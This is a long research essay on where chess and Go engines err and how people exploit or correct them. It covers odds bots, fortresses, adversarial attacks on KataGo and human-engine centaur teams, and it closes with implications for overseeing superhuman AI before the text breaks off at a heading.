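Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain how exploiting an opponent can beat error-free play. Choosing each option at random a third of the time is unexploitable, but it only breaks even on average against someone who always throws rock, while always throwing paper wins every time until the opponent notices. Leela retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, even when this worsens its position, and chooses odd pawn structures unfamiliar to people. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, playing the best moves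 matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that an engine often has to accept an even worse position, for example by sacrificing more pawns.

Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* reports that in the 14–2 blitz match mentioned earlier, Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost 13, including ten in a row. He had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. He still did better than other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win. Nakamura lost a later match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, according to the grandmaster Larry Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

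Engine strength alone does not explain these scores. In slower games at knight odds, Komodo Dragon, another top engine, had the best earlier result against grandmasters, with three wins, eight draws and ten losses. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, reports that a version of Leela trained for odds games won 14, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The opponents were different and the Lenderman match was unofficial, but Leela's 83% of the points is far above Komodo Dragon's 33%.

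### Why more calculation can make an engine worse

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports a controlled comparison in which versions of Leela played without a queen against a fixed opponent. With ordinary search, Leela won more often when it examined 800 positions per move than when it examined 100, but its results worsened at 20,000. As it searched deeper, it found more good defences for the opponent, so it began to avoid traps that the real opponent would have fallen into.

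Joshi's method, search-contempt, keeps the imagined opponent weak. When it is the opponent's turn in a line Leela is examining, the search at first works normally, visiting the replies that turn out well more often. After a fixed number of visits, it freezes each reply's share of them. From then on it picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions, even if one of them proves to be a blunder. It still searches Leela's own moves in full.

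| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Both versions had the same handicap and the same amount of calculation, so the difference in each row comes from what the search assumes about the opponent. If we treat these percentages as scores, the gap at 800 positions equals about 160 Elo points. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 Elo points in online games against people.

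### Where the odds engines' knowledge of people comes from

The first version of LeelaKnightOdds used only a general setting called contempt, which makes the engine evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that this version already played blitz at about the level of a 2700-rated grandmaster while a knight down. The developers then trained special networks. According to Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and another developer in the same discussion, they proceed as follows:

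1. They start with a strong Leela network, since training from scratch would take millions of games.
2. Leela plays 100,000 to 500,000 games with a piece missing against a network that imitates people. The first opponents included versions of Maia, and the developers later made their own.
3. The two never swap roles, so the new network learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other.
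4. During real games, search-contempt uses these expectations to look for moves that people are likely to answer badly.

The knowledge that makes Leela so dangerous therefore comes from records of human games, through a model of how humans move. No expert gives advice during play about what Nakamura finds difficult. The odds engines are good evidence that knowledge of human error is valuable, perhaps worth more than a knight in a blitz game, and they show that a program can supply it.

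People still help prepare the bots. Kaufman writes the opening book, adjusts the settings for each handicap and decides which new networks are good enough to use, mainly by testing them against human-like programs. His judgement as a grandmaster may well improve the bots, but nobody seems to have measured by how much, for example by comparing his openings with ones a program selected.

### Opponents who have time, and opponents who learn

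Exploiting an opponent's mistakes works only as long as the opponent keeps making them. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event with supervised players who had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move. Leela, playing a rook down, won 18 games, drew eight and lost five against players with an average rating of 2166. In blitz it had scored slightly better, about 75% of the points, against top-50 grandmasters with an average rating of 2714. The organisers calculated that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points to Leela's opponents, somewhat more than the usual estimate of 500 for chess without odds. Even with that time, every player who beat Leela needed an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess' scale.

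Players also learn how to beat an exploiter. In early 2026 the Leela Chess Zero team offered $300 to the first strong titled player to make a plus score in 30 games against a bot that gave up its queen for a knight. The team's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second, almost all against international masters and grandmasters. Only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 to 14, after a losing score on his first day. He said his many earlier games against the queen-odds bots had helped. A poker player who always calls can also be beaten once the opponent stops bluffing, although Leela's habits are much harder to exploit.

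The bots also have a weakness that knowing more about the individual opponent could fix. Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so after a bad opening it often allows an early draw by repetition. In Jerusalem, weaker players accepted these draws, while stronger ones played on and did worse relative to their ratings. Telling the bot its opponent's rating might solve this without an expert's help.

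A coach who has worked with the opponent might know more, such as which unfamiliar pawn structures the player handles worst. To test this, the coach could choose the bot's opening in a random half of the games, with the usual opening book choosing in the rest. If the result of a game has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, detecting an improvement of 5 percentage points would take about 2,000 games. The odds bots had played more than a million games by December 2025, but a single player and coach could not supply enough, so the study would need many such pairs.

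## Where are the engines themselves wrong?

The odds engines exploit human mistakes, but engines make mistakes too. Someone who notices an engine's mistake knows something about the position's true value, which doesn't depend on who is playing. The result of a game can't prove the mistake by itself, because players often win positions that were lost with best play. The evidence has to come from a proof, an exact solver like the one for Go endgames, or much deeper analysis.

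### A fortress that anyone can check

A fortress is a position in which one side is far behind in material but the other side can't break through. The physicist Roger Penrose composed an extreme example, which *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes in a set of test positions for chess programs:

- White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6.
- Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5.

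By the usual piece values, Black is 29 pawns ahead, but the position is a draw. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns have no legal moves, so only the bishops can move. All three bishops are on dark squares, so they can never attack White's king and pawns, which are all on light squares. White only has to keep moving the king diagonally and avoid capturing a rook, since that would release Black's other pieces. After 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, either player can claim a draw.

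Engines struggle with drawn positions in which neither side can make progress, because the material balance doesn't change as they search. In one example, Black is still ahead by the equivalent of 29 pawns wherever the search stops, and the draw may be 100 half-moves away. Copeland wrote in *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* that engines would call this position an easy win for Black.

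Fortresses also occur in real games. McShane describes one from April 2025, in which Stockfish, playing White against Leela, evaluated its position as essentially a certain win. On move 47, Leela gave up its queen on f5 and then put a bishop on f6. White still had a queen and two rooks, but they had no way into Black's position. Stockfish moved them around for more than 30 moves and then sacrificed a rook, but the game still ended in a draw after 132 moves.

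More search does not reliably correct this kind of error. Monroe and Chalmers, in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), describe another Leela fortress, which Stockfish evaluated at +7 after examining 11 billion positions. For over 100 moves, its evaluation stayed above +3, which they equate with a winning chance of more than 99%.

McShane writes that people can easily see the fortress in the 2025 game. But Leela found it during play, so comparing two engines would have exposed the error without human help. People also misjudge fortresses. In a 1970 game, Laszlo Hazai offered his queen for a knight, and Arshak Petrosian, playing White, took it at once. The position locked up completely and the game was drawn, although later analysis showed that Petrosian could have won by waiting.

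Newer engines may no longer make some of these errors. Copeland's article dates from the time of Stockfish 13, six major versions ago. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 rating points stronger than Stockfish 18, but Stockfish's release notes don't mention fortresses, and nobody seems to have tested Stockfish 19 on these positions and published the results. The 2025 game is the most recent clear example of such an error.

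### Long plans and the limit of search

Engines can also miss a win because it takes too many moves. Copeland gives examples in which White has to bring the king a long way around the board to win, but many engines just shuffle their pieces. No single step of such a plan improves the evaluation much, so a selective search may discard the plan before it reaches the win.

Plaskett's puzzle, a famous composed endgame, shows how an engine can misjudge a position. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish 14 on it. White starts with two knight checks and a bishop check, 1 Nf6+ Kg7 2 Nh5+ Kg6 3 Bc2+, and soon gives up the knight and a newly promoted queen. At a nominal depth of 30, Stockfish put Black ahead by 2.84 pawns. In a corrected version of the puzzle, White has a forced checkmate 30 half-moves deep, but Stockfish needed a nominal depth of 37 to find it. The methods that let it search promising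 lines so deeply had given the sacrifices low priority.

Unlike the fortress, this error went away with more search. Many other famous engine errors have also disappeared. When Garry Kasparov resigned a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, both sides had missed a drawing line. In 2004, Vladimir Kramnik relied on an engine's evaluation that he was winning in a prepared line, and lost because Peter Leko had let his own engine calculate for longer. Copeland reports that by 2021 engines immediately evaluated both positions correctly.

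New examples can also come from machines. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) includes computer-generated positions in which Stockfish often needs a long search to find the best line. Stockfish's difficulty with them doesn't show that a person would do any better.

### How a weak program beat KataGo

The best-documented error of a superhuman engine is in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which loses under the computer rules they used. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new attacker, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training took.

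| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any person when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacker wins by capturing one huge group of stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker places a small group, leads KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring, when it is too late to save it.

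In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer David Wu suggests why the engine misjudges groups that loop back on themselves. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. Players can usually tell whether a small eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is normally false. This rule fails when the group forms a loop, because its stones are connected around the loop. Such loops are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so its network applies patterns from ordinary groups. Wu adds that nobody fully understands why neural networks make this mistake.

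### Finding the error, understanding it and using it

A machine search found this weakness, but people chose what to search for. One of the researchers, Michael Dennis, had earlier constructed a board position that KataGo misjudged, and this inspired the project. After the search, people studied the attacker's games and worked out what it was doing.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and another of the researchers, learned the method from these games and used it without computer help during play. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another Go engine, when each examined 100,000 positions per move.

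By contrast, Shin Jin-seo received two stones when he beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026. According to 羊城晚报, he protected his lead in the second game with an opening that settled much of the board early. The conditions differed, and Shin faced a newer KataGo with some protection against circular attacks. Still, knowing one specific weakness helped Pelrine far more than general skill could have.

The attacking program plays Go poorly in general, and even amateurs beat it. It also did much worse against engines it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People transferred the idea more successfully, and other players have since used it against several engines, including these two.

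### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from circular positions, and later increased the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won again with a slightly different circle.

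In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others. In one, they trained an attacker, then trained KataGo to resist it, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from neighbouring points step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how well new attackers did against each repair.

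| Repair | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Circular training positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. After the nine rounds, another new attacker won 81% at 512 positions per move but 4% at 4,096. None of the repairs removed the weakness, though. To people, the new circles look much like the old ones and are about as easy to defend against.

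Tseng and colleagues found another weakness, the "gift". KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one in return, but it can't, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier whole-board position. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but worked less well against deeper search.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates the two types of layer. In 720 games that began with a circle already on the board, the original attacker beat a conventional network 70% of the time and the mixed one 24% of the time. But the team did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and the improvement may not hold against one. KataGo's repaired networks had also done well against the original attacker but lost to its successors.

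In the Go Magic interview, published in March 2026, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the circular positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because the circle's size, its eyes and the free points of the surrounding groups can combine in far too many ways to cover with examples. A person often grasps the idea after seeing a few examples.

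KataGo has kept improving. Its training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and transformer networks followed in the summer. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, says the transformers make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but it has not reported testing them on circular groups. Nobody seems to have published an attack on a network newer than May 2024, so we don't know how often a newly trained attacker would beat today's KataGo.

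### How often do people find such errors unaided?

Nobody has counted the engines' errors, and the known ones are not a random sample, because people publish only the searches that find an error.

| Error | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| KataGo and circular groups | a program trained to beat KataGo |
| KataGo's "gift" | another such program |
| KataGo's misjudgement of a small-board fight | a longer search by KataGo |
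| Stockfish and the 2025 fortress | Leela, during the game |
| Rybka in locked positions | human players |
| Go engines on a problem from the early 1700s | human analysts |

The small-board error comes from KataGo Books, a site with opening analysis for small boards. The program that extended the analysis corrected several of KataGo's quick judgements in this way.

The last two rows show that people can find engine errors. Copeland describes a three-minute game in which Nakamura locked the position against the chess engine Rybka and gave up two rooks for lesser pieces. The rooks were useless in the locked position, but Rybka's evaluation counted them as a winning advantage. Rybka then sacrificed a pawn to avoid a draw under the 50-move rule, and Nakamura won. In Go, Wu recounts on the Jane Street blog that Thomas Redecker publicised the failure of all modern engines on problem 120 of the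 *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a classic collection. Wu later trained KataGo specifically on that problem. Correspondence chess players, who have days for each move, also look for errors in their engines' analysis.

Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited circular groups before their attack. So an error can go unnoticed for years even if a person can understand it in minutes.

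Even an expert who is good at spotting engine errors would be hard to rely on across all positions if those errors are rare. Suppose an engine seriously misjudges one position in 10,000, and an expert notices every such error but also wrongly objects to 1% of the other evaluations. Only about one in 100 of the expert's objections would be right. Now suppose the expert looks only at locked chess positions where the engine's evaluation shows a large advantage but its play makes no progress, and that one in five of those evaluations is wrong. If the expert still catches every error and wrongly objects to 1% of the other evaluations, 96% of the objections would be right. The expert's most useful contribution may be knowing which kinds of position the engine is likely to misjudge. Once someone has described those positions, a program can look for them too.

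### Does it matter if the positions are rare?

Almost nobody meets these positions in normal play, which is a good reason for someone reviewing an ordinary game not to worry about them. If an engine lost one game in 10,000 that it would otherwise have won, its average score would fall by 0.01 percentage points. Between equal opponents, that is worth about 0.07 rating points, which is negligible beside the 44 points that Stockfish gained with its latest version.

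But an opponent who knows the weakness can steer games toward it. The attacker reached a winning circle in almost every game, so an error with almost no effect on KataGo's average strength made it lose 97% of its games. A single rating can't describe both an engine's average strength, over the positions and opponents it usually meets, and its worst-case strength, against the most damaging opponent possible. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so no single scale can rank these players by who beats whom.

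The Go case is limited evidence about other engines. The attackers could train against a copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In chess, no one appears to have published a comparably reliable way to beat a current version of Stockfish. The recent fortresses saved a draw for the weaker side, and building them required another top engine.

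## Do human-engine teams still beat the engine alone?

People can find some engine errors, so a person might improve an engine's play by stepping in at the right moment. Teams of people and engines, which players call centaurs, often finished ahead of engines playing alone between 2005 and 2008. Nobody seems to have shown that they still do, and almost every top-level game between centaurs is now a draw.

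### Two amateurs and three computers

In 1998 Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player could consult an engine during the game. He drew his first match, against Veselin Topalov, 3–3, a month after beating him 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. The engines apparently cancelled out much of Kasparov's advantage. The match could not show whether the players added anything to the engines, because no engine played alone.

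The PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments, held between 2005 and 2008, made that comparison possible by admitting people, engines and any combination of the two. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, Steven Cramton (US rating 1685) and Zackary Stephen (1398), won the first event. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had engines and a strong human colleague, by 2.5 to 1.5. They used three ordinary computers. Two machines running the chess program Hydra on special hardware, one with 16 processors and the other with 32, had gone out before the quarter-finals.

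In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), the winners say they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each partner then analysed different lines, and they compared the results from two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They also say they could get past the horizon effect, in which an engine misjudges a position because the decisive event lies just beyond the end of its search. A person can do this by playing out a promising line on the board and starting a new search at its end.

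They rejected the engines' advice at least once in the decisive game. On move 23 nearly all their engines recommended a quiet pawn move, but they moved the queen to make it harder for Dobrov to advance his central pawns. They also used information that the engines did not have. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of engine games, and the partners chose a move order that they expected Dobrov to answer with the line they had prepared. When he started spending two or three minutes per move, they concluded that he was out of his preparation.

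A program could have done some of this work, such as comparing two engines and searching again from the end of a line. So the tournament shows that these amateurs used their engines better than their opponents did, but not how much of the benefit required a person.

### How did engines do without people?

Engines playing alone soon got closer to winning. The table shows four events in which their results are known.

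| Event | Winner | Engines playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | Cramton and Stephen | one qualified for the knockout stage, then lost badly to a grandmaster with a weaker computer |
| April 2006 | Zor_champ, using Hydra | Rybka came third |
| July 2006 | Vasik Rajlich's team | three copies of Rybka reached the tie-breaks for places in the final |
| June 2007 | Rajlich | Rybka on 32 processors won the preliminary stage but not the final |

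The closest comparison comes from the second event, where Rajlich, an International Master and Rybka's programmer, came second with his engine's help, just ahead of Rybka playing alone (Nickel, 2006, *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*). But one tournament is weak evidence, and Rajlich may have had a better computer or a newer version of his program. The organisers evidently thought 45 minutes per game gave people too little time to help, because they planned to allow more time in the next event so that people could play "a more constructive role".

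In 2007, Rybka finished first among 112 participants in a preliminary stage, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Rajlich won the final a week later. ChessBase's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* describes a game from the event in which a centaur (a human-engine team) profited from something beyond an engine's horizon.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs, or human-engine teams, took first place in all eight tournaments. This is weaker evidence that people helped than it seems. It isn't clear how much the people behind Zor_champ contributed, since Nickel describes the team as driven by Hydra. And if 90% of the strong entries had included a person, centaurs would have won all eight events 43% of the time even if people had added nothing. Results also varied a lot from one stage to the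 next. Nickel's *Xakru is the new Freestyle Champion* reports that the Czech pair who won the fourth event had come only tenth in its preliminary stage.

Some teams did well repeatedly. The Chess Drum's *Anson Williams… King of Freestyle Chess* credits Williams with 23 wins and one loss in 51 games over four events, although nobody on his team was a rated player. If the other 27 games were draws, he scored 72%, about what a player would be expected to score against opponents rated 160 points lower on average. His team also won a 30-player event in 2014, ahead of Alvin Alcala, who had no human teammates. One of the team's four members, Nelson Hernandez, specialised in opening databases (Ang, 2014, *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*).

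### Did better chess players make better partners?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared how the same people did with and without engines. It covered 112 rated players who had entered centaur or engine tournaments, using their games from 3,281 tournaments held up to 2017. In the engine tournaments, held from 2014 to 2016, people chose and configured the engines, but the engines chose the moves.

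| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games that ended in a draw | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length in half-moves | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |

In conventional chess, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win a game. In centaur chess, the player's rating had no detectable effect on the chance of winning and only a very small one on the chance of losing. The engine's rating did not predict the results either, perhaps because most players could get similarly strong engines.

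Earlier results in centaur tournaments were a better predictor of success. Players whose earlier results were one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. Krakowski and colleagues interpret this as a separate skill in working with engines. They found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners, and ten of these had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average rating was 1994.

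Better equipment may explain part of this skill. The researchers controlled for the number of games played and, in some analyses, for the engine's rating, but not for the speed of the player's computer. A player with a faster machine or a better opening database would also do well repeatedly. The researchers searched extensively but found no explanation of how people add value in engine tournaments, so it is hard to say what else the person contributed.

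The study also does not show whether centaurs beat engines, because it compares players only within each type of tournament. The higher share of decisive games in centaur chess was not necessarily caused by human mistakes, since the centaur events began in 2005, when engines were weaker. The study does show that chess skill did not distinguish successful centaurs from unsuccessful ones, so a grandmaster's judgement was probably not the main thing that people added.

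### Simulated teams of Maia and Leela

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested whether a weaker, human-like partner could improve an engine's play, using teams made up only of programs. They paired a version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1900 with a version of Leela that did not search ahead. The team played 1,000 games against a weak version of Stockfish, using 500 openings with each colour. When Maia and Leela agreed on a move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a third program, the "manager", chose between their moves.

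| How the team chose its moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Stockfish 14 as manager, very shallow search | 47.8% |
| Stockfish 14 as manager, best result with deeper search | 50.1% |
| Network trained to manage this team | 54.4% |
| Oracle | 79.9% |

Choosing at random gave the team a score between those of the two partners. With Stockfish as manager, the team beat both partners, achieving complementarity, but making Stockfish search much deeper hardly helped. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is because Stockfish judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. It might choose a sharp move that wins only if the next five moves are perfect, and then Maia or Leela would have to find them. A strong human expert could make the same mistake when choosing moves for a weaker team.

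The trained network did better even though it was given only the position and not the two suggested moves. It had learned from the results of many games which partner's move to choose in which kinds of position. But at its deepest setting Stockfish would have scored 94% playing alone, so anyone who wanted to win would have done better to use it without the team.

The oracle's 80% suggests that a perfect manager could gain far more. Whenever the partners disagreed, the oracle played out the rest of the game from each proposed move, using the better partner and an exact copy of the opponent. It then chose the move with the better result. No person can do this during a game, because it requires knowing how the opponent will reply to every move.

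Much of the oracle's gain may also come from seeing lucky results in advance. Suppose two moves are equally good and each leads to a win 40% of the time. Someone who can see both results before choosing will win whenever at least one move works. If the results are independent, that is 1 − 0.6², or 64% of the time. The score rises by 24 points even though an expert would have no basis for choosing between the moves. Each further disagreement gives the oracle another chance to gain this way. The gap between 54% and 80% therefore does not measure what a more skilful manager could achieve.

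The gains also shrank as Leela got stronger. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three stronger versions of Leela and stronger opponents, both Stockfish and a trained network improved on the weakest version, but neither improved on the other two. The oracle still made large gains, mostly by choosing Maia's move in a few important positions. Today's centaurs resemble the most unequal of these teams, but with a much stronger engine.

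### Correspondence chess

People may need time to help an engine, and correspondence chess gives them days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines.

Its 33rd world championship final started in November 2022 with 17 players and ended in August 2025. According to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 126 of the 136 games were draws and ten were wins. All ten wins were due to the sudden death of the former champion A. S. Dronov. The ten players who gained a point from this drew all their other games and shared the title. The next final had already started in December 2024, with only 15 players because the organisers could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part.

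Decisive games used to be common. Jon Edwards, who won the previous final, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards himself won with a margin of two, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. In Edwards (2023), *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he gives three examples of how a person could still go beyond the engines of the time:

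- In one game, the standard book recommended castling, which engines liked because it kept an extra pawn. But Black could have drawn the resulting endgame with a blockade. Edwards offered an exchange of rooks instead and reached an endgame that he won.
- In a game from 2017, he played a new move that seems to lose a piece when an engine searches briefly. The point becomes clear only several moves later.
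- In the world championship final, he chose an opening with a fixed pawn structure and manoeuvred for about 40 moves to make his opponent advance a pawn. He believed he could force a further advance, but not before the 50-move rule allowed a draw. He tried another plan and the game was drawn.

Edwards thinks such long manoeuvres may be the main hope left for people. His three examples support this only modestly. Two predate the strong neural-network engines, and the plan in the third did not win. He also chose the examples himself and included no games in which his ideas made things worse.

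Others believe that people no longer contribute anything. A reader commenting on *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) argues that computers now play each other in correspondence chess, as they already do without people in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). The results of the last final are consistent with this view, but also with the view that every finalist made a real contribution and none made a losing mistake.

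### Why draws hide what people add

If good play from the starting position always leads to a draw, a person who understands the game better than the engine gets the same result as one who copies its moves. Even an engine that sometimes errs leaves little room for improvement. Nickel puts the draw rate in many correspondence tournaments at around 98%. Suppose two identical engines draw 98% of their games and win 1% each. Even if a person joined one of them and prevented half of its losses, the team's score would rise from 50% to only 50.25%. Detecting that improvement would take about 4,500 games, or more than 30 finals as large as the last one.

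Correspondence tournaments also don't compare human-engine teams with engines playing alone, because every entry officially has a person behind it. If one player won more often than the others, that might show that some people use engines better, but not that the best of them improve on an engine playing alone.

A finer scoring system could separate some of the draws. Nickel describes a 13-player, 78-game tournament that began in November 2025 to test such a system by Venceslav Rutar. A win is worth 5 points and a loss 0. According to the comments, a draw normally gives 3 points to a player with more material and 1 to the opponent, or 2 each if material is equal. But the new system also changes what counts as good play. Most engines are built to play for ordinary wins and draws, so people might do better just by adjusting their engines to the new rules. That contribution would disappear if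 a developer made the same adjustment.

### Starting from unbalanced positions

To reduce draws, engine tournaments start games from openings that give one side a clear advantage. In a forum thread started by Uski (2025), *ICCF tries to value draws*, members discuss an ICCF event that uses such openings for players rated around 2500. One participant welcomed a tournament in which he expected 99% of the games to be decisive.

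The best openings for measuring a person's contribution are close to the border between a win and a draw, where one better decision can change the result. An opening that White nearly always wins produces few draws, but if each pair of opponents plays it once with each colour, nearly every pair of games ends 1–1. A person's contribution is then as hard to see as in a tournament full of draws.

Suppose that when two identical engines play each other from such openings, White wins half the games and the rest are draws. If a person's help raises a team's win rate with White from 50% to 55% and cuts its loss rate with Black from 50% to 45%, its average score rises by 2.5 percentage points. Detecting this would take about 780 games. If the changes were twice as large, around 200 games would be enough.

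A fair test would compare the team with the same engine running alone on the same computer and doing the same amount of calculation. The organisers could randomly choose the games in which a person may override the engine. They should also include a program that compares several engines and extends promising lines automatically, as Cramton and Stephen did by hand. If a team beats the single engine but not this program, its advantage comes from a better way of using engines that no longer requires a person.

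Locked positions like the fortresses described earlier are worth testing separately, since people have sometimes recognised them when engines did not. A large benefit limited to such positions could easily go unnoticed in an average over ordinary openings.

### How chess compares with other human-AI teams

Experiments outside chess give little reason to expect that adding a human helps when the AI is much stronger. The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. The table shows the difference in performance, in standard deviations, between teams and the better of the human or AI working alone.

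| Type of comparison | Team's gain or loss |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |

Choosing a chess move with a modern engine falls into two of the rows that show losses. One set of experiments shows that relative ability matters. People identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also judge better when to trust the AI.

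Chess engines have moved much further ahead of people since the freestyle tournaments. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that people therefore have fewer chances to improve the engine's choices, but can spoil them as easily as before. They expect people to remain useful for tasks such as choosing and supervising the engines, and Krakowski and colleagues found that skill matters in these tasks.

The early freestyle results may be a real exception to the pattern, because engines were already stronger than people in 2005. Freestyle players had practised with their engines and could check an idea before playing it, whereas people in most of the experiments only received the AI's advice and made the final decision.

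A team can also benefit when its members make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI models did better than either alone because the two made different mistakes. A chess engine makes so few mistakes in ordinary positions that a partner with different weaknesses has little to correct.

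Teams might avoid some of the losses by dividing the work in advance, for example by having a person prepare the openings and the engine choose every later move. Only three of the 106 experiments tested a fixed division of tasks. Their average gain was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether this helps.

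## What does this imply for overseeing superhuman AI systems?

Oversight means people checking, correcting or approving what an AI system does. Chess and Go players have worked with superhuman programs for years, so their experience offers some evidence of what human checking can achieve. The argument from games to oversight has four steps:

1. The system's output leaves out something that matters.
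2. People know part of what is missing.
3. No program can supply that knowledge as well or as cheaply.
4. Adding people's judgement improves the final decision.

The evidence gets weaker from step 1 to step 4. Park's skews support step 1, because human results from level positions differ in ways that Stockfish's evaluation does not predict. Anderson and colleagues' quiz partly supports step 2, because participants could often tell in which position a player had blundered. But a simple statistical model did better than they did, and nobody has tested whether experts add anything to the best models of human play, so step 3 remains open. For step 4, human-engine teams won the early freestyle tournaments, but nearly all top correspondence games now end in draws, so we can't tell from them whether people still help.

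### What might an overseer know?

An overseer might know how people will act on an output. An AI system could give correct instructions that many patients will misread when taking a medicine, much as an engine may rate a position as equal even though many players will lose from it. An overseer might also know what people want, for example that a patient would rather stay at home than have the treatment with the best odds. Or the overseer might notice that the output is wrong.

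| Knowledge | Evidence from games | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| How people will act | repeatable skews in level positions; engines that win after giving up a piece | strong evidence that the knowledge is valuable, weak evidence that it has to come from a person |
| What people want | almost none, because the rules fix the goal | no conclusion either way |
| The system's errors | fortresses in chess, circular groups in Go | strong evidence that people can understand some errors, weak evidence that they find them unaided |

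A chess player who needs only a draw can tell the engine so once, and nobody then has to check that each move suits that goal. People can rarely state what they want from an AI system so completely in advance, so chess is a poor guide to how much checking is needed to make sure the system does what they want.

### Contradictions in a chess engine

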